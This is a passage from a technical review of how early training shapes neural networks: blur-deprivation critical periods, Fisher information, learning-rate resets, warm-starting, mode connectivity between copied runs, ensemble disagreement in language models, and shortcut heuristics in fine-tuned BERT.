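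The first layer's filters, the small patterns its units respond to, fit this explanation. Many of them picked out fine detail in a network trained without blur, but all were smooth in a network trained only on blurred pictures. They stayed smooth if the blur ended after the critical period, so the network still did not use fine detail during 160 epochs of training on sharp pictures. Gradient starvation may be part of the reason, since a network that already fits most labels using coarse patterns has little error left to learn fine ones from.

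### Fisher information

Achille and colleagues explain the critical period in terms of Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive a network's output is to its weights. Suppose the network assigns probability $p_w(y|x)$ to label $y$ for picture $x$. If we change the weights by a small amount $\delta w$, the average change in these probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another), is approximately

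$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta w^{\top} F\,\delta w$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information. It is far too large to compute in full, so they tracked its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries:

$$\operatorname{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(y|x)}\,\bigl\|\nabla_w \log p_w(y|x)\bigr\|^2$$

Researchers estimate the trace by taking a training picture, drawing a label at random from the network's own probabilities, and computing how steeply the logarithm of that label's probability changes with the weights. The trace is the average of this steepness squared.

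In an undisturbed network, the trace of the Fisher information rose sharply during the first epochs and then fell, while accuracy kept improving slightly. The network's sensitivity to a temporary blur rose and fell at about the same time. Without blur, most of the Fisher information was in the middle layers, but blurred pictures shifted it to the top layers. Some of the information moved back if the blur ended early, but its distribution hardly changed afterwards if the blur lasted until epoch 100.

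From this they infer that a network forms strong connections early, suited to whatever data it has, and then loses the ability to redistribute them, which they call a loss of "information plasticity". The account also has a geometric version, because Fisher information approximates the curvature of the loss. In this version, training passes through a narrow, sharply curved region into a wide valley, and a network that enters the wrong valley stays there.

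The match in timing suggests this mechanism but doesn't establish it. The researchers fitted the two curves to each other using an exponential function with three adjustable parameters, and many quantities change quickly early in training and slowly later. The trace of the Fisher information also tends to fall as a network grows more confident about its training pictures, whether or not the network could still change. With respect to the network's output scores, the expected squared gradient is $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. For two classes, this is 0.5 when both are equally probable and about 0.02 when one has a probability of 99%.

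The evidence from individual layers is more specific, because it differs between networks that recovered and networks that didn't. But it may describe the failure to recover without explaining it, since the distribution across layers will stay the same if the weights barely move after the blur ends, for whatever reason.

*Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2020) reports an intervention, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. Adding a penalty on the trace of the Fisher information matrix to the training loss made networks perform significantly better on new data. A very large trace early in training also went with poor final results. Early Fisher information therefore probably affects how well a network ends up performing, but this does not establish the claim at issue, that the later fall in the trace leaves the network unable to recover from blur.

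### Disturbing one of two sources

An experiment with two inputs comes closer to a competition between features. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, cut each CIFAR-10 picture into a left and a right half. Each half went through its own early layers, and the network then added the results and processed them further. The two pathways carried different information, unlike those in the linear network that Kleinman and colleagues studied a year later. The researchers blurred the right half for the first part of training, then trained the network on two sharp halves for 180 epochs.

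To find out which half the network used, they measured how much each unit in the final layer varied with each input. Let $V_L$ be the variance of a unit's activity when the left half changes and the right half stays fixed, and $V_R$ the variance in the opposite case. The unit's relative source variance is

$$\frac{V_L - V_R}{V_L + V_R}$$

A value near 0 means the unit responds equally to both halves, and a value near 1 or −1 means it responds to only one.

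After normal training, most units scored near 0, meaning they responded about equally to both halves of the image. When the right half had been blurred for long enough early in training, they responded almost exclusively to the left half, even after 180 more epochs with both halves sharp. Accuracy also fell, but much less, because the left half alone is usually enough to recognise the object.

In a second experiment both halves were sharp, but during the early period they came from different pictures, and the label matched one of the two at random. After a long period of this, almost every unit responded to only the left half or only the right. Accuracy again fell less than this internal change might suggest.

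The loss was larger in a task that required both inputs. Kleinman and colleagues trained a transformer to recognise 400 human actions from pairs of video frames, where the motion is visible only by comparing the two. Training lasted 120 epochs, and for 20 of them the paired frames came from unrelated videos. When those 20 epochs fell at a sensitive time, final accuracy dropped by up to 20%.

They suspected that the two inputs were competing to predict the same label, so they tried a first stage of training without labels. The network saw both frames with 75% of the patches hidden and had to fill in the missing parts, which the other frame often helps with. It then learned the action labels in another 20 epochs. With this method, mismatched frames during 200 of the 800 epochs of the first stage did little harm.

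This supports the competition account, though the two conditions differed in more than the objective. The reconstruction network trained for much longer, and its final stage began with a raised learning rate, which might have helped it recover. In a run without mismatched frames, the final stage made the balance between the two inputs only slightly more even, which is some evidence against this alternative explanation.

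### Restoring the learning rate

The learning rate is a problem for the original blur experiment too. In their main runs, Achille and colleagues multiplied it by 0.97 after every epoch. When a network switched from blurred to sharp pictures, its learning rate was therefore about 30% of the initial rate if the switch came at epoch 40, 16% at epoch 60, and under 5% at epoch 100. The blurred networks trained on as many sharp pictures as the control, but those pictures changed their weights much less. A falling rate would also make a late blur look harmless, because the weights hardly move while it lasts.

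In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Stanisław Pawlak repeated the experiment with ResNet-18 and found a similar loss of accuracy. When he reset the learning rate to its initial value of 0.1 at the end of the blur, most of that loss disappeared. Higher restart rates gave better final accuracy. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs of blur, when the ordinary schedule would have kept the rate well above that, lowered accuracy further. This graded effect is good evidence that the learning rate limited recovery.

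Achille and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated their experiment at a constant learning rate. They still found a critical period, although it lasted longer, so a falling rate cannot be the whole cause. But their constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the initial rate in the main experiment, and the ordinary schedule takes about 128 epochs to fall that far. At this constant rate, updates are small throughout training, including when the sharp pictures arrive. The two findings are compatible if a low rate prevents recovery, whether or not the rate started low. A constant rate of 0.05 would be a better test, although the network might not reach full accuracy unless the rate is lowered at the end.

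Even a constant learning rate can become smaller in effect, as Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, explain. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. In an idealised network of this kind, doubling all the weights leaves the output unchanged, but a step of a given size now changes the direction of the weights by less. For gradient descent the effective learning rate is

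$$\tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the overall size of the weights. If the weights grow during training, the effective rate falls even when $\eta$ stays constant. Lyle and colleagues kept the size of the weights fixed and raised the rate again partway through training. The networks then changed their internal features more quickly and did better on new data in several settings, including image classification with a growing training set. The increase has to be temporary, because the network needs small steps to finish learning.

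This could help explain why Achille and colleagues found shorter, sharper critical periods in networks without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Their own explanation is that weight decay slows the network's convergence and stops the higher layers from compensating for the blur, which pushes the lower layers to learn new features. No one has directly tested either explanation yet.

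After resetting the learning rate, Pawlak trained the network on sharp images for 160 epochs, as many as the control had. So the earlier training on blurred images did little harm when a complete new round of training followed, but the experiment doesn't show whether a shorter round would have repaired the damage.

### When only some classes are corrupted

In another experiment, Pawlak corrupted only the pictures of certain classes during the early period. The final network confused these classes with the others unusually often. When he corrupted half of the classes, the network often gave pictures from the first five classes labels from the last five, and vice versa. It did not confuse the classes that were always clean with one another this often.

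This is likely because the network had learned to use the corruption as a feature. The corruption was enough to separate the affected classes from the rest, so the network needed the content of the pictures only to distinguish classes within each group. Once the corruption was removed, the network was weak at telling affected classes from unaffected ones, which it had never had to learn from content. Similarly, in run A, texture left little error from which to learn shape.

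Pawlak concludes that raising the learning rate helps less with this kind of damage, but gives no figure. The case still matters because overall accuracy can stay high while the errors are concentrated in a few classes. It is the only one of his experiments in which a particular shortcut worked on the early data.

### Warm-starting

Early training can harm a network even when the images are undamaged. Engineers who receive new data often want to continue training an existing network instead of starting again, which is called warm-starting. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on a random half of a dataset until the networks fit it, and then on the whole dataset. They compared these with networks that started from random weights and trained on the whole dataset from the beginning.

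| Model and training method, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy from fresh weights | Accuracy after warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Three-layer network, Adam | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression, gradient descent | 40.5% | 39.6% |

Adam is a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. Accuracies are low throughout because Ash and Adams used a small constant learning rate and did not vary the pictures artificially. The warm-started ResNet could still learn, since it fitted the training pictures as well as the other ResNet did, but what it learned worked less well on new pictures. Warm-starting hardly affected logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum.

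Even a few early epochs on half of the data caused some harm. Both halves came from the same source, so the early pictures looked like the later ones, but there were fewer of them, which made it easier for the network to fit the labels by memorising details of individual pictures. Pawlak found that a long early period on only 1,000 clean pictures did more damage than blur did. Resetting the learning rate removed this damage completely.

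Ash and Adams also found learning rates and batch sizes that closed the gap, but these networks took about as long to train as fresh ones. Their final weights had little relation to those from the first round, so they had recovered largely by forgetting what they learned in it. After training on blurred images, high learning rates may likewise reverse an early choice partly by discarding what the network learned along with it.

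A cheaper remedy is to shrink every weight and add a little random noise before training on the new data:

$$w \leftarrow \lambda w + \text{noise}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

In a simple network without normalisation or bias terms, shrinking the weights leaves the predicted class unchanged but makes the network less confident. That increases the error on pictures it had already fitted, so old and new pictures again produce gradients of similar size. When Ash and Adams added data 1,000 pictures at a time, networks shrunk with $\lambda = 0.6$ matched the accuracy of networks trained from scratch and trained much faster. Shrinking restores the residual in the growth equation, so it may also help a neglected feature to grow, though Ash and Adams did not test this.

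### When does the critical period end?

The range of epoch 40 to 60 does not hold in general. In *One Period to Rule Them All*, Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025) tried to locate the end of the critical period within a single training run. They define it as the epoch after which extra training measures, such as adding altered copies of the images, bring little or no benefit. They trained 200 versions of one ResNet on CIFAR-10, each of which stopped using the altered copies at a different epoch, and placed the end of the critical period at epoch 24 of 200.

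To find this point without 200 runs, they tracked how far the weights had turned from their starting direction:

$$1 - \frac{w_0 \cdot w_t}{\lVert w_0\rVert\,\lVert w_t\rVert}$$

This distance rises quickly at first and then levels off. After scaling both axes, they took the critical period to end when the slope over five epochs fell below 45 degrees, which also happened at epoch 24. The learning rate had not fallen by then, so the schedule did not cause the levelling off.

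The rule is useful for saving computing time, but the choice of epoch 24 is partly a judgement that later gains were too small to justify the extra computing time. Continuing the extra copies until about epoch 60 produced somewhat better networks. In total, the extra copies improved accuracy by only about one percentage point. Stopping at the point given by the rule lowered a larger ResNet's accuracy by 0.32 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.36 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

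Later data still mattered. When Fukase and colleagues cut the training set to 1% after the critical period, restoring the full data for just the last epoch raised accuracy by up to 2 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 11 on CIFAR-100. Their critical period therefore ends when one kind of help stops being useful, which need not be when early harm becomes hard to reverse.

### What final accuracy can tell us about feature choice

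A large drop in accuracy after early blur does not show whether a network relies on shape or texture. A network can also neglect a redundant feature without any drop in accuracy, as run A does. The units that responded to only one half of a picture are a real example, because what they relied on changed a great deal while accuracy changed little.

Accuracy can rise even as a network relies less on texture. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on pictures whose sharpness, contrast and colour improved gradually, roughly as an infant's vision does. In one version, the share of shape answers on conflict images rose from 0.34 to 0.70, while accuracy rose slightly, from 63% to 65%. In a related version, improving contrast alone gave a share of 0.73 and improving sharpness alone gave only 0.41,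 so blur was not the main cause. The changes continued throughout training, so this was not purely an early deprivation. Still, networks that received the same degradations in random order had a weaker shape preference, which suggests that timing had some effect.

The effect of early blur also depends on the test pictures. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) blurred all the pictures early in training and some of them later. Their ResNet-18 made more errors on clean CIFAR-10 pictures (6.92% against 5.24%) but fewer on pictures with noise, fog and other corruptions (18.78% against 25.03%). They argue that early blur is not simply harmful. However, blurring a fifth of the pictures throughout training worked almost as well, so the early timing probably contributed little. When they left out the later blurred pictures,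 the clean error was 20.21% after only 20 blurred epochs. They attribute this to forgetting, which is puzzling because forgetting blurred pictures should not cause errors on sharp ones.

The most direct evidence on feature choice comes from Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025), in *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*. They trained a convolutional network on blurred grey pictures for 100 epochs, then on sharp colour pictures for another 100. On conflict images, it gave much more weight to shape than a network trained on sharp colour pictures for all 200 epochs. The result held across five seeds and in a version with a falling learning rate. Removing the quarter of first-layer filters least sensitive to colour eliminated the shape preference, while removing the most colour-sensitive quarter had much less effect. The smooth filters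 that persisted in the blur experiment of Achille and colleagues may therefore both reduce a network's accuracy and incline it towards shape.

Early blur does not always have a lasting effect. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, reduced the blur in steps over 40 epochs and then trained on sharp pictures for 20. The resulting network was only slightly better at recognising blurred objects than one trained without any blur, even though the learning rate in those last 20 epochs was a hundredth of its initial value. Networks trained on a mixture of blurred and sharp pictures throughout remained able to recognise blurred objects.

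A network can therefore quickly lose a skill that is no longer useful for its training data, but keep a preference for shape for 100 epochs. This was a mild test of the preference, because shape still predicted the labels in the sharp pictures, so training put little pressure on the network to change. To find out whether the preference would last under stronger pressure, an experimenter would have to make texture a better predictor of the labels than shape.

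## Experiments that copy a run partway and train the copies separately

Unlike deprivation experiments, which change the data a network sees early in training, copying experiments change only the random noise after a certain step. This tests whether noise after that step can still change the outcome. Repeating the test from different points in a run shows roughly when it no longer can. Most of these experiments judge the outcome by where the copies end up in the space of possible weights, not by a conflict test.

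### The design and the loss barrier

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, set out the standard procedure. They trained an image network to step $k$ of a run lasting $T$ steps, made two copies, and trained both to step $T$. The copies saw the pictures in different orders and with different random alterations. This gives two sets of final weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. They then built 30 networks spaced evenly along the straight line between $w_1$ and $w_2$ and measured the error $E$ of each. The barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two ends:

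$$B = \max_{0\le\alpha\le 1} E\bigl(\alpha w_1 + (1-\alpha)w_2\bigr) \;-\; \tfrac12\bigl(E(w_1)+E(w_2)\bigr)$$

Suppose the two copies misclassify 8% and 9% of the test pictures. Each weight in the network halfway between them is the average of that weight in the two copies. If this network misclassifies 60% and is the worst on the line between the copies, the barrier is 60 − 8.5 = 51.5 percentage points. If the worst network on the line misclassifies 9.5%, the barrier is 1 point. Frankle and colleagues averaged over nine pairs of copies and counted anything under 2 points as no barrier, which means the copies are in the same basin.

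Some later papers, including *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024), subtract $\alpha E(w_1) + (1-\alpha)E(w_2)$ instead of the plain average. The highest point is usually halfway along the line, where the two formulas agree.

Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one. For example, a network with two weights, $f = a\,b\,x$, can fit $y = x$ with either $a = b = 1$ or $a = b = -1$. Halfway between these solutions, both weights are zero and the network outputs zero for every input. With $x$ scaled to variance one, half the mean squared error is 0 at both solutions and 0.5 at the midpoint. The two solutions compute the same function, so an error barrier between two networks does not by itself show that they behave differently.

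### The results of 2020

When Frankle and colleagues copied a network before its first training step, the copies almost always ended in different basins. On the line between them, error rose to the level of random guessing. The one exception was LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits. Every network they tested reached a point early in training after which its copies shared a basin:

| Network | Data | Copies share a basin from |
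|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | The start |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 of 63,000 (1.5%) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 of 63,000 (3%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 (16%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 (20%) |

Copies made later in training have fewer steps left and a lower learning rate, so the barrier between them might shrink only because they have less chance to drift apart. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained every copy of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full $T$ steps and restarted the learning-rate schedule from the beginning. The barriers were indistinguishable from before. This is a stronger control than most of the blur experiments had, because it rules out that the copies stayed together only because their weights could hardly move.

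The percentages are based on error on test pictures, and they change when error is measured on training pictures instead. By that measure, ResNet-50 reached the same point later, and Inception-v3 did not reach it within the range tested.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, found that ResNet-20's basin is decided even sooner, within two to three epochs of training on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They also tracked how the network's way of learning changed over the same period. For a network with one output and squared error, a small gradient step on an example $x'$ with answer $y'$ changes the output on another example $x$ by about

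$$\Delta f(x) \approx \eta\,\bigl(y' - f(x')\bigr)\,K(x,x'), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$$

The function $K$, the network's kernel, measures how strongly learning from one picture carries over to another. Suppose that in run A, $K$ is large between a striped circle and a striped square but small between a striped circle and a dotted circle. Then what the network learns from the striped circle carries over more to other striped pictures than to other circles, which favours texture over shape.

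In an extremely wide network with a small learning rate, the kernel barely changes during training. In ResNet-20 it changed very quickly during the same few epochs in which the barrier disappeared, then slowly and steadily after that. The same happened with a constant learning rate. To test how much the changes in the kernel helped, Fort and colleagues fixed it at various points and used it for the rest of training. A kernel from epoch 3 or 4 gave at most a third of the error of the kernel from the start, but matching ordinary training required a kernel from somewhere between epoch 30 and epoch 90, out of 200.

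The network's basin was fixed by about epoch 3, but the network kept learning to generalise from one picture to another for at least ten times as long. This is a reason to doubt that the basin alone determines which features the network will use.

### Removing all noise except one disturbance

Both studies used ordinary training noise, which disturbs a copy at every step after the copying, so they can't separate the network's sensitivity at step $k$ from the effect of later noise. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed this noise in *The Butterfly Effect*. They copied a ResNet-20, changed the weights of one copy once, and then trained both copies on the same batches, with the same image augmentations and no hardware randomness. Any difference at the end of training must come from that one change.

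At the start of training, almost any disturbance led to a large barrier, even one about 0.01% the size of the starting weights or a change to a single weight. This sensitivity fell very quickly, and the same disturbances applied 0.5% of the way through training produced much smaller barriers. That is well before the 3% mark reported by Frankle and colleagues, and during the warm-up, the first 2% of training, when the learning rate was rising.

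Runs were still sensitive halfway through training, however, when a disturbance of 10% of the size of the starting weights produced a barrier. The size of disturbance that a run can absorb keeps growing as training goes on, so it is misleading to speak of one moment when the outcome becomes settled. The 3% figure probably marks the point at which this size exceeds the noise of one particular training recipe.

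Larger batches, a longer warm-up and a wider, shallower network all made runs less sensitive to disturbances, while the Adam optimiser and weight decay made them more sensitive. Combining the wider, shallower network with the longer warm-up helped further but did not remove the barriers caused by disturbances at the start of training. The direction of the disturbance mattered only after the early phase, when an extra step along the gradient of a random batch did more damage than random noise of the same size.

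The image in the title comes from chaos theory, in which a tiny difference grows exponentially. Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in the distance between the copies and in the barrier, and found it in neither.

A barrier might also arise because the copies have similar hidden units in a different order. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, moves a network in weight space without changing its output. Averaging the original weights with the rearranged ones mixes unrelated units, which can create a barrier between two networks that compute the same function. Kwok and colleagues used an algorithm to reorder the units of one copy to match the other as closely as possible, and the barriers did not shrink. The algorithm is approximate and could have missed a better match. But the copies' internal responses to the same pictures also differed more when the barrier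 was higher, so the networks probably did compute different things.

### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable

Kwok and colleagues tested whether longer training makes a network more stable, meaning harder to disturb, when it learns something new. They studied fine-tuning, in which a network that has already learned one task (pretraining) continues training on another. Longer pretraining did make the image networks more stable. A ResNet-50 pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was more stable after longer pretraining, and also more stable than one that learned the two datasets in the opposite order.

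Language models did not follow this pattern. Kwok and colleagues took MultiBERT models saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining and fine-tuned each on several language tasks. In two of the tasks, which involve judging whether a text answers a question or supports a claim, the model with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. The researchers saw a similar loss of stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger and more recent language model, on mathematical word problems.

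Their tentative explanation is that very long pretraining fits the network so closely to its original text that small changes disrupt it. Nobody has confirmed this yet. Whatever the cause, long training doesn't guarantee that later noise will have little effect, at least once the task changes.

### A gradual law in language models

The most recent results concern language models during pretraining. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) studies ensembles, groups of models whose disagreement indicates how uncertain a prediction is. Training one model partway and then training copies of it separately takes less compute than training every member from scratch, but the copies may disagree less because they share a history. The paper measures how much this reduces their disagreement.

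The models were small transformers that predict text one byte (roughly one character) at a time. Each run used 200 bytes of training text per parameter. The models were copied after 1, 5, 25 or 125 bytes per parameter, and the copies then trained on the same remaining text in different orders.

To measure disagreement, they combined the predictions of two models by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities. The combined prediction has a lower loss than the two models have on average, and the size of this improvement is the disagreement. It is zero if the models always predict the same thing. They compared it with the disagreement between two models that had different starting weights and data orders from the first step. If the copies share the first $b$ of $T$ units of training, the share of this seed-to-seed disagreement that they lose is approximately

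$$1 - R \approx 0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

For copies that share the first 1% of training, $0.01^{0.445}$ is about 0.129, so they disagree about 11% less. Sharing 10% reduces disagreement by about 31%, and sharing half reduces it by about 63%. The reduction grows roughly as the square root of the fraction shared, steeply at first and then more slowly. Doubling the reduction takes nearly five times as much shared training.

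Two copies made at the midpoint of training therefore still end up disagreeing more than a third as much as two unrelated models do. Noise in the second half of training still has a considerable effect.

The measurements behind the law are reasonably consistent across five model sizes, from about 3 million to 170 million parameters. On held-out educational web text, copies that shared the first 0.5% of training disagreed 5–10% less than the unrelated pair did. The reduction was 30–34% for copies that shared 12.5% of training, and 62–75% for those that shared 62.5%. A separate fit to these numbers gave slightly different constants, 0.846 and 0.467. Both fits exclude the smallest model because its earliest copies disagreed more than the unrelated pair did.

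Each size had only one original run and one unrelated run for comparison, so the uncertainty is larger than the smooth curve suggests. The law also has to fail near the end of training, because copies that share all of training are identical and should lose 100% of the disagreement, but the formula gives 86%. Among the copies made latest in training, the largest model kept 38% of the disagreement, while the smallest model in the fit kept 25%. If that trend continues, models of practical size would be more sensitive to late noise than the law implies, though two numbers from single runs are weak evidence.

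### Why one curve is sharp and the other gradual

In ResNet-20, copies that share the first 3% of training have no barrier between them. In the byte-level models, copies that share the same fraction should still disagree about 82% as much as unrelated runs do. The barrier depends on the error of networks whose weights lie between those of the copies, while disagreement compares the copies' own predictions, so these results don't by themselves show a large difference between image networks and language models.

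Fort and colleagues measured both the barrier between copies and their disagreement in the same image network. To measure disagreement, they counted the test pictures that two copies labelled differently and divided by the number expected if the copies' errors were unrelated. With ten classes and an error rate of 8% each, networks with unrelated errors would disagree on about 15% of pictures. The barrier fell to nearly zero for copies made after two to three epochs, but disagreement kept falling as they made the copies later than that. They trained these networks long enough, and at a constant learning rate, to rule out a lack of time or a falling rate as the explanation.

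So the image networks also have a gradual curve, and most of the contrast probably comes from the choice of measure. A barrier stops changing once it falls to zero, which makes the change look like a sudden event. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, looked for such an event in the local shape of the loss, but two measures of how closely the loss resembled a simple bowl showed no obvious change at the point in training from which copies share a basin. A proper comparison between vision and language would require measuring both barriers and disagreement in the same language models.

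### Does one basin mean one feature?

Suppose an experimenter copies run A at 3% of training and finds no barrier between the finished copies. The linear model from the mathematics above shows why one or both copies might still not follow texture.

Take the run from the earlier worked example, in which texture has a slight head start, and a mirror-image run in which shape has it. Both fit the training data perfectly. On a conflict test the first always follows texture and the second always follows shape. The barrier between them depends on the number of weights per chain:

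| Weights per chain | Final shares of winner and loser | Barrier in training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5001 and 0.4999 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 and 0.44 | about 0.000005 |
| 3 | 0.84 and 0.16 | about 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.96 and 0.04 | about 0.10 |

With three weights per chain, each weight in the winning chain ends at about 0.943 and each in the losing chain at about 0.546. Halfway between the two runs, every weight is about 0.744. Each chain then contributes $0.744^3$, or 0.412, so the network outputs 0.824 of the right answer. The residual is 0.176, which gives a loss (half the squared residual) of 0.015, compared with 0.5 for a network that outputs zero.

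With one or two weights per chain, there is practically no barrier between networks that give opposite answers on every conflict picture. If we measure the barrier by counting misclassified pictures, as Frankle and colleagues did, there is none in any row, because the halfway network's output always has the right sign. Real networks may well have higher barriers than these toy ones, but the toy networks are enough to show that two networks in the same basin don't always use the same feature.

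In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) directly examined how basins relate to features. They counted two networks as using the same mechanisms if both were unaffected by the same changes to the input, such as moving an artificial cue or replacing the object. Their main test used CIFAR-10 pictures with a small box whose position revealed the label. ResNet-18 networks trained with the box relied on it, while networks trained without it ignored it. The researchers found a barrier on the straight line between the two kinds of network, even after reordering the units, but they easily found curved paths without one.

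They conjecture that if a barrier survives such reordering, the mechanisms always differ. They do not claim that the absence of a barrier means the mechanisms are the same, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also warns against that inference. Lubana and colleagues give the counterexample of a purely linear network, in which any two solutions can be averaged without increasing the loss, as in the first row of the table.

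They add that two different mechanisms are more likely to have no barrier between them if they are about equally complex. This matters for run A because the seed can only decide between closely matched features, and for those a missing barrier is the weakest evidence about the choice. The box in the pictures was much easier to learn than the objects, so it was a favourable case for the barrier test.

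A barrier is also weak evidence that two networks made different choices about one particular feature. Ritter and colleagues' 15 image classifiers started from different seeds, so they almost certainly ended in different basins, yet all of them preferred shape to colour. Many features compete during training, and the outcome of any of these small contests might put two networks in different basins. This fits the extreme sensitivity that Kwok and colleagues found, because in the linear race, changing one weight by 0.01% could change the winner only if the two features were almost exactly tied. Different basins do sometimes match different heuristics, as Juneja and colleagues found in fine-tuned language models, but showing this requires a conflict test.

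Yunis provides some evidence that networks in one basin can disagree about many individual pictures, including ones they were trained on. He trained many copies from the same point and counted the training pictures that every copy classified correctly. In networks that did not fit the training data perfectly, this count was well below the number that any single copy classified correctly.

Any weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns of different strengths, and Yunis found that the strongest patterns settle into their final form well before training ends. Copies with no barrier between them had similar strong patterns, while copies with a barrier did not. When he disturbed the weights before these patterns had settled, the similarity disappeared and a barrier appeared at the same time. Yunis suggests that averaging two networks preserves the patterns they share and weakens the rest, which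 does little harm if the rest are unimportant. If so, a missing barrier is much better evidence about features that the strongest patterns carry than about features that depend on the weaker ones.

### From noise to changed data

Even a perfect test of feature choice, applied to copies made at every step, would show only when noise can no longer change the choice, not whether the choice would survive a change of data. For example, copies made after the last step of training are identical, so noise can't change any outcome by then. But a change of data could still easily reverse some of those outcomes, as it does in the linear model once texture becomes useless.

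Experiments on real networks suggest the same thing, though no one has run both tests on the same network. Frankle and colleagues found that ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 settles into its basin by step 2,000, or about epoch 5. Achille and colleagues first trained networks on blurred CIFAR-10 images, and these could still recover reasonably well if the blur was removed by about epoch 40. The networks had probably settled into a basin long before then, but they still made good use of the sharp images.

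Basins may still affect how easily a choice can be reversed. Lubana and colleagues continued training some of their box-reliant networks on pictures without the box. At low learning rates, a network could stay in its basin and keep relying on the box, but at a high learning rate it left the basin and stopped relying on the box. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) keeps the training noise identical and changes the data, so any barrier between the finished networks must come from the data. Adding a conflict test to that design and starting the data change at different points in training would show whether the choice of feature becomes harder to reverse at the same time as the basin becomes fixed.

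## Following which rule a run adopts while the data stay the same

To find out when a run's choice of feature settles, researchers can keep the training data the same, repeat a conflict test throughout training, and see when the result stops changing. Some runs keep the rule they adopt early. Others change rules long after they have mastered the training task, and some are still changing when training ends.

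### Basins that match different heuristics

The best evidence that a basin can correspond to a rule comes from *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), which studied copies of the language model BERT, each fine-tuned on one of several tasks. Within each task, every run started from the same pretrained weights. The seed determined only the starting weights of a small new output layer and the order of the training examples.

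In one task, called MNLI, the network reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first. It can get many examples right by answering yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer" form a conflict test for this heuristic, because the words are the same but the second sentence does not follow. A published test set, HANS, contains many such pairs.

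Juneja and colleagues took 100 networks fine-tuned on MNLI and measured the loss along the straight line between each pair. The ordinary barrier can miss a bump on such a line. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50. It never rises above its value at the ends, so the barrier is zero, even though a hump separates two dips. They therefore used the convexity gap, the largest barrier $B$ on any stretch of the line:

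$$G(w_1,w_2)=\max_{u,\,v}\;B(u,v)$$

$u$ and $v$ can be any two points on the line from $w_1$ to $w_2$. In the example, the stretch between the two dips gives a gap of 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15.

They then treated the gaps as distances and applied spectral clustering, a standard method that places the networks on a map according to these distances and divides them into groups. The networks formed two groups, with small gaps within each group and larger gaps between them. The clustering used only the loss on ordinary MNLI examples, not the HANS scores.

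| | Larger group | Smaller group (12 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on HANS pairs where word overlap misleads | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The two groups therefore differ much more on the conflict test than on ordinary examples. Guessing would score 50% on the conflict pairs, so word overlap usually misled even the larger group, though less often than the other group. The larger group's scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

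Networks in the larger group more often made a different mistake, which was to treat a sentence as implying every clause inside it. For example, they would treat "If the train is late, we will walk" as implying that the train is late. A network needs some grasp of grammar to make this mistake, because it has to recognise the clause. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger group uses sentence structure, while the smaller one treats a sentence more like an unordered bag of words.

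Reordering the hidden units did not remove the gaps, because the matching algorithm found the units already in order. The basins are still connected, though, by curved paths between the two groups along which loss on ordinary examples stays nearly constant. A network could therefore in principle move from one group to the other without getting worse at its task.

### Drift and entrenchment during fine-tuning

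To check whether networks in the worse group just needed more training, Juneja and colleagues repeated the clustering at three stages of fine-tuning on another task, QQP, which involves judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Some networks that relied on the cruder heuristic and lay near the boundary between the groups drifted towards the better group. Networks near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre.

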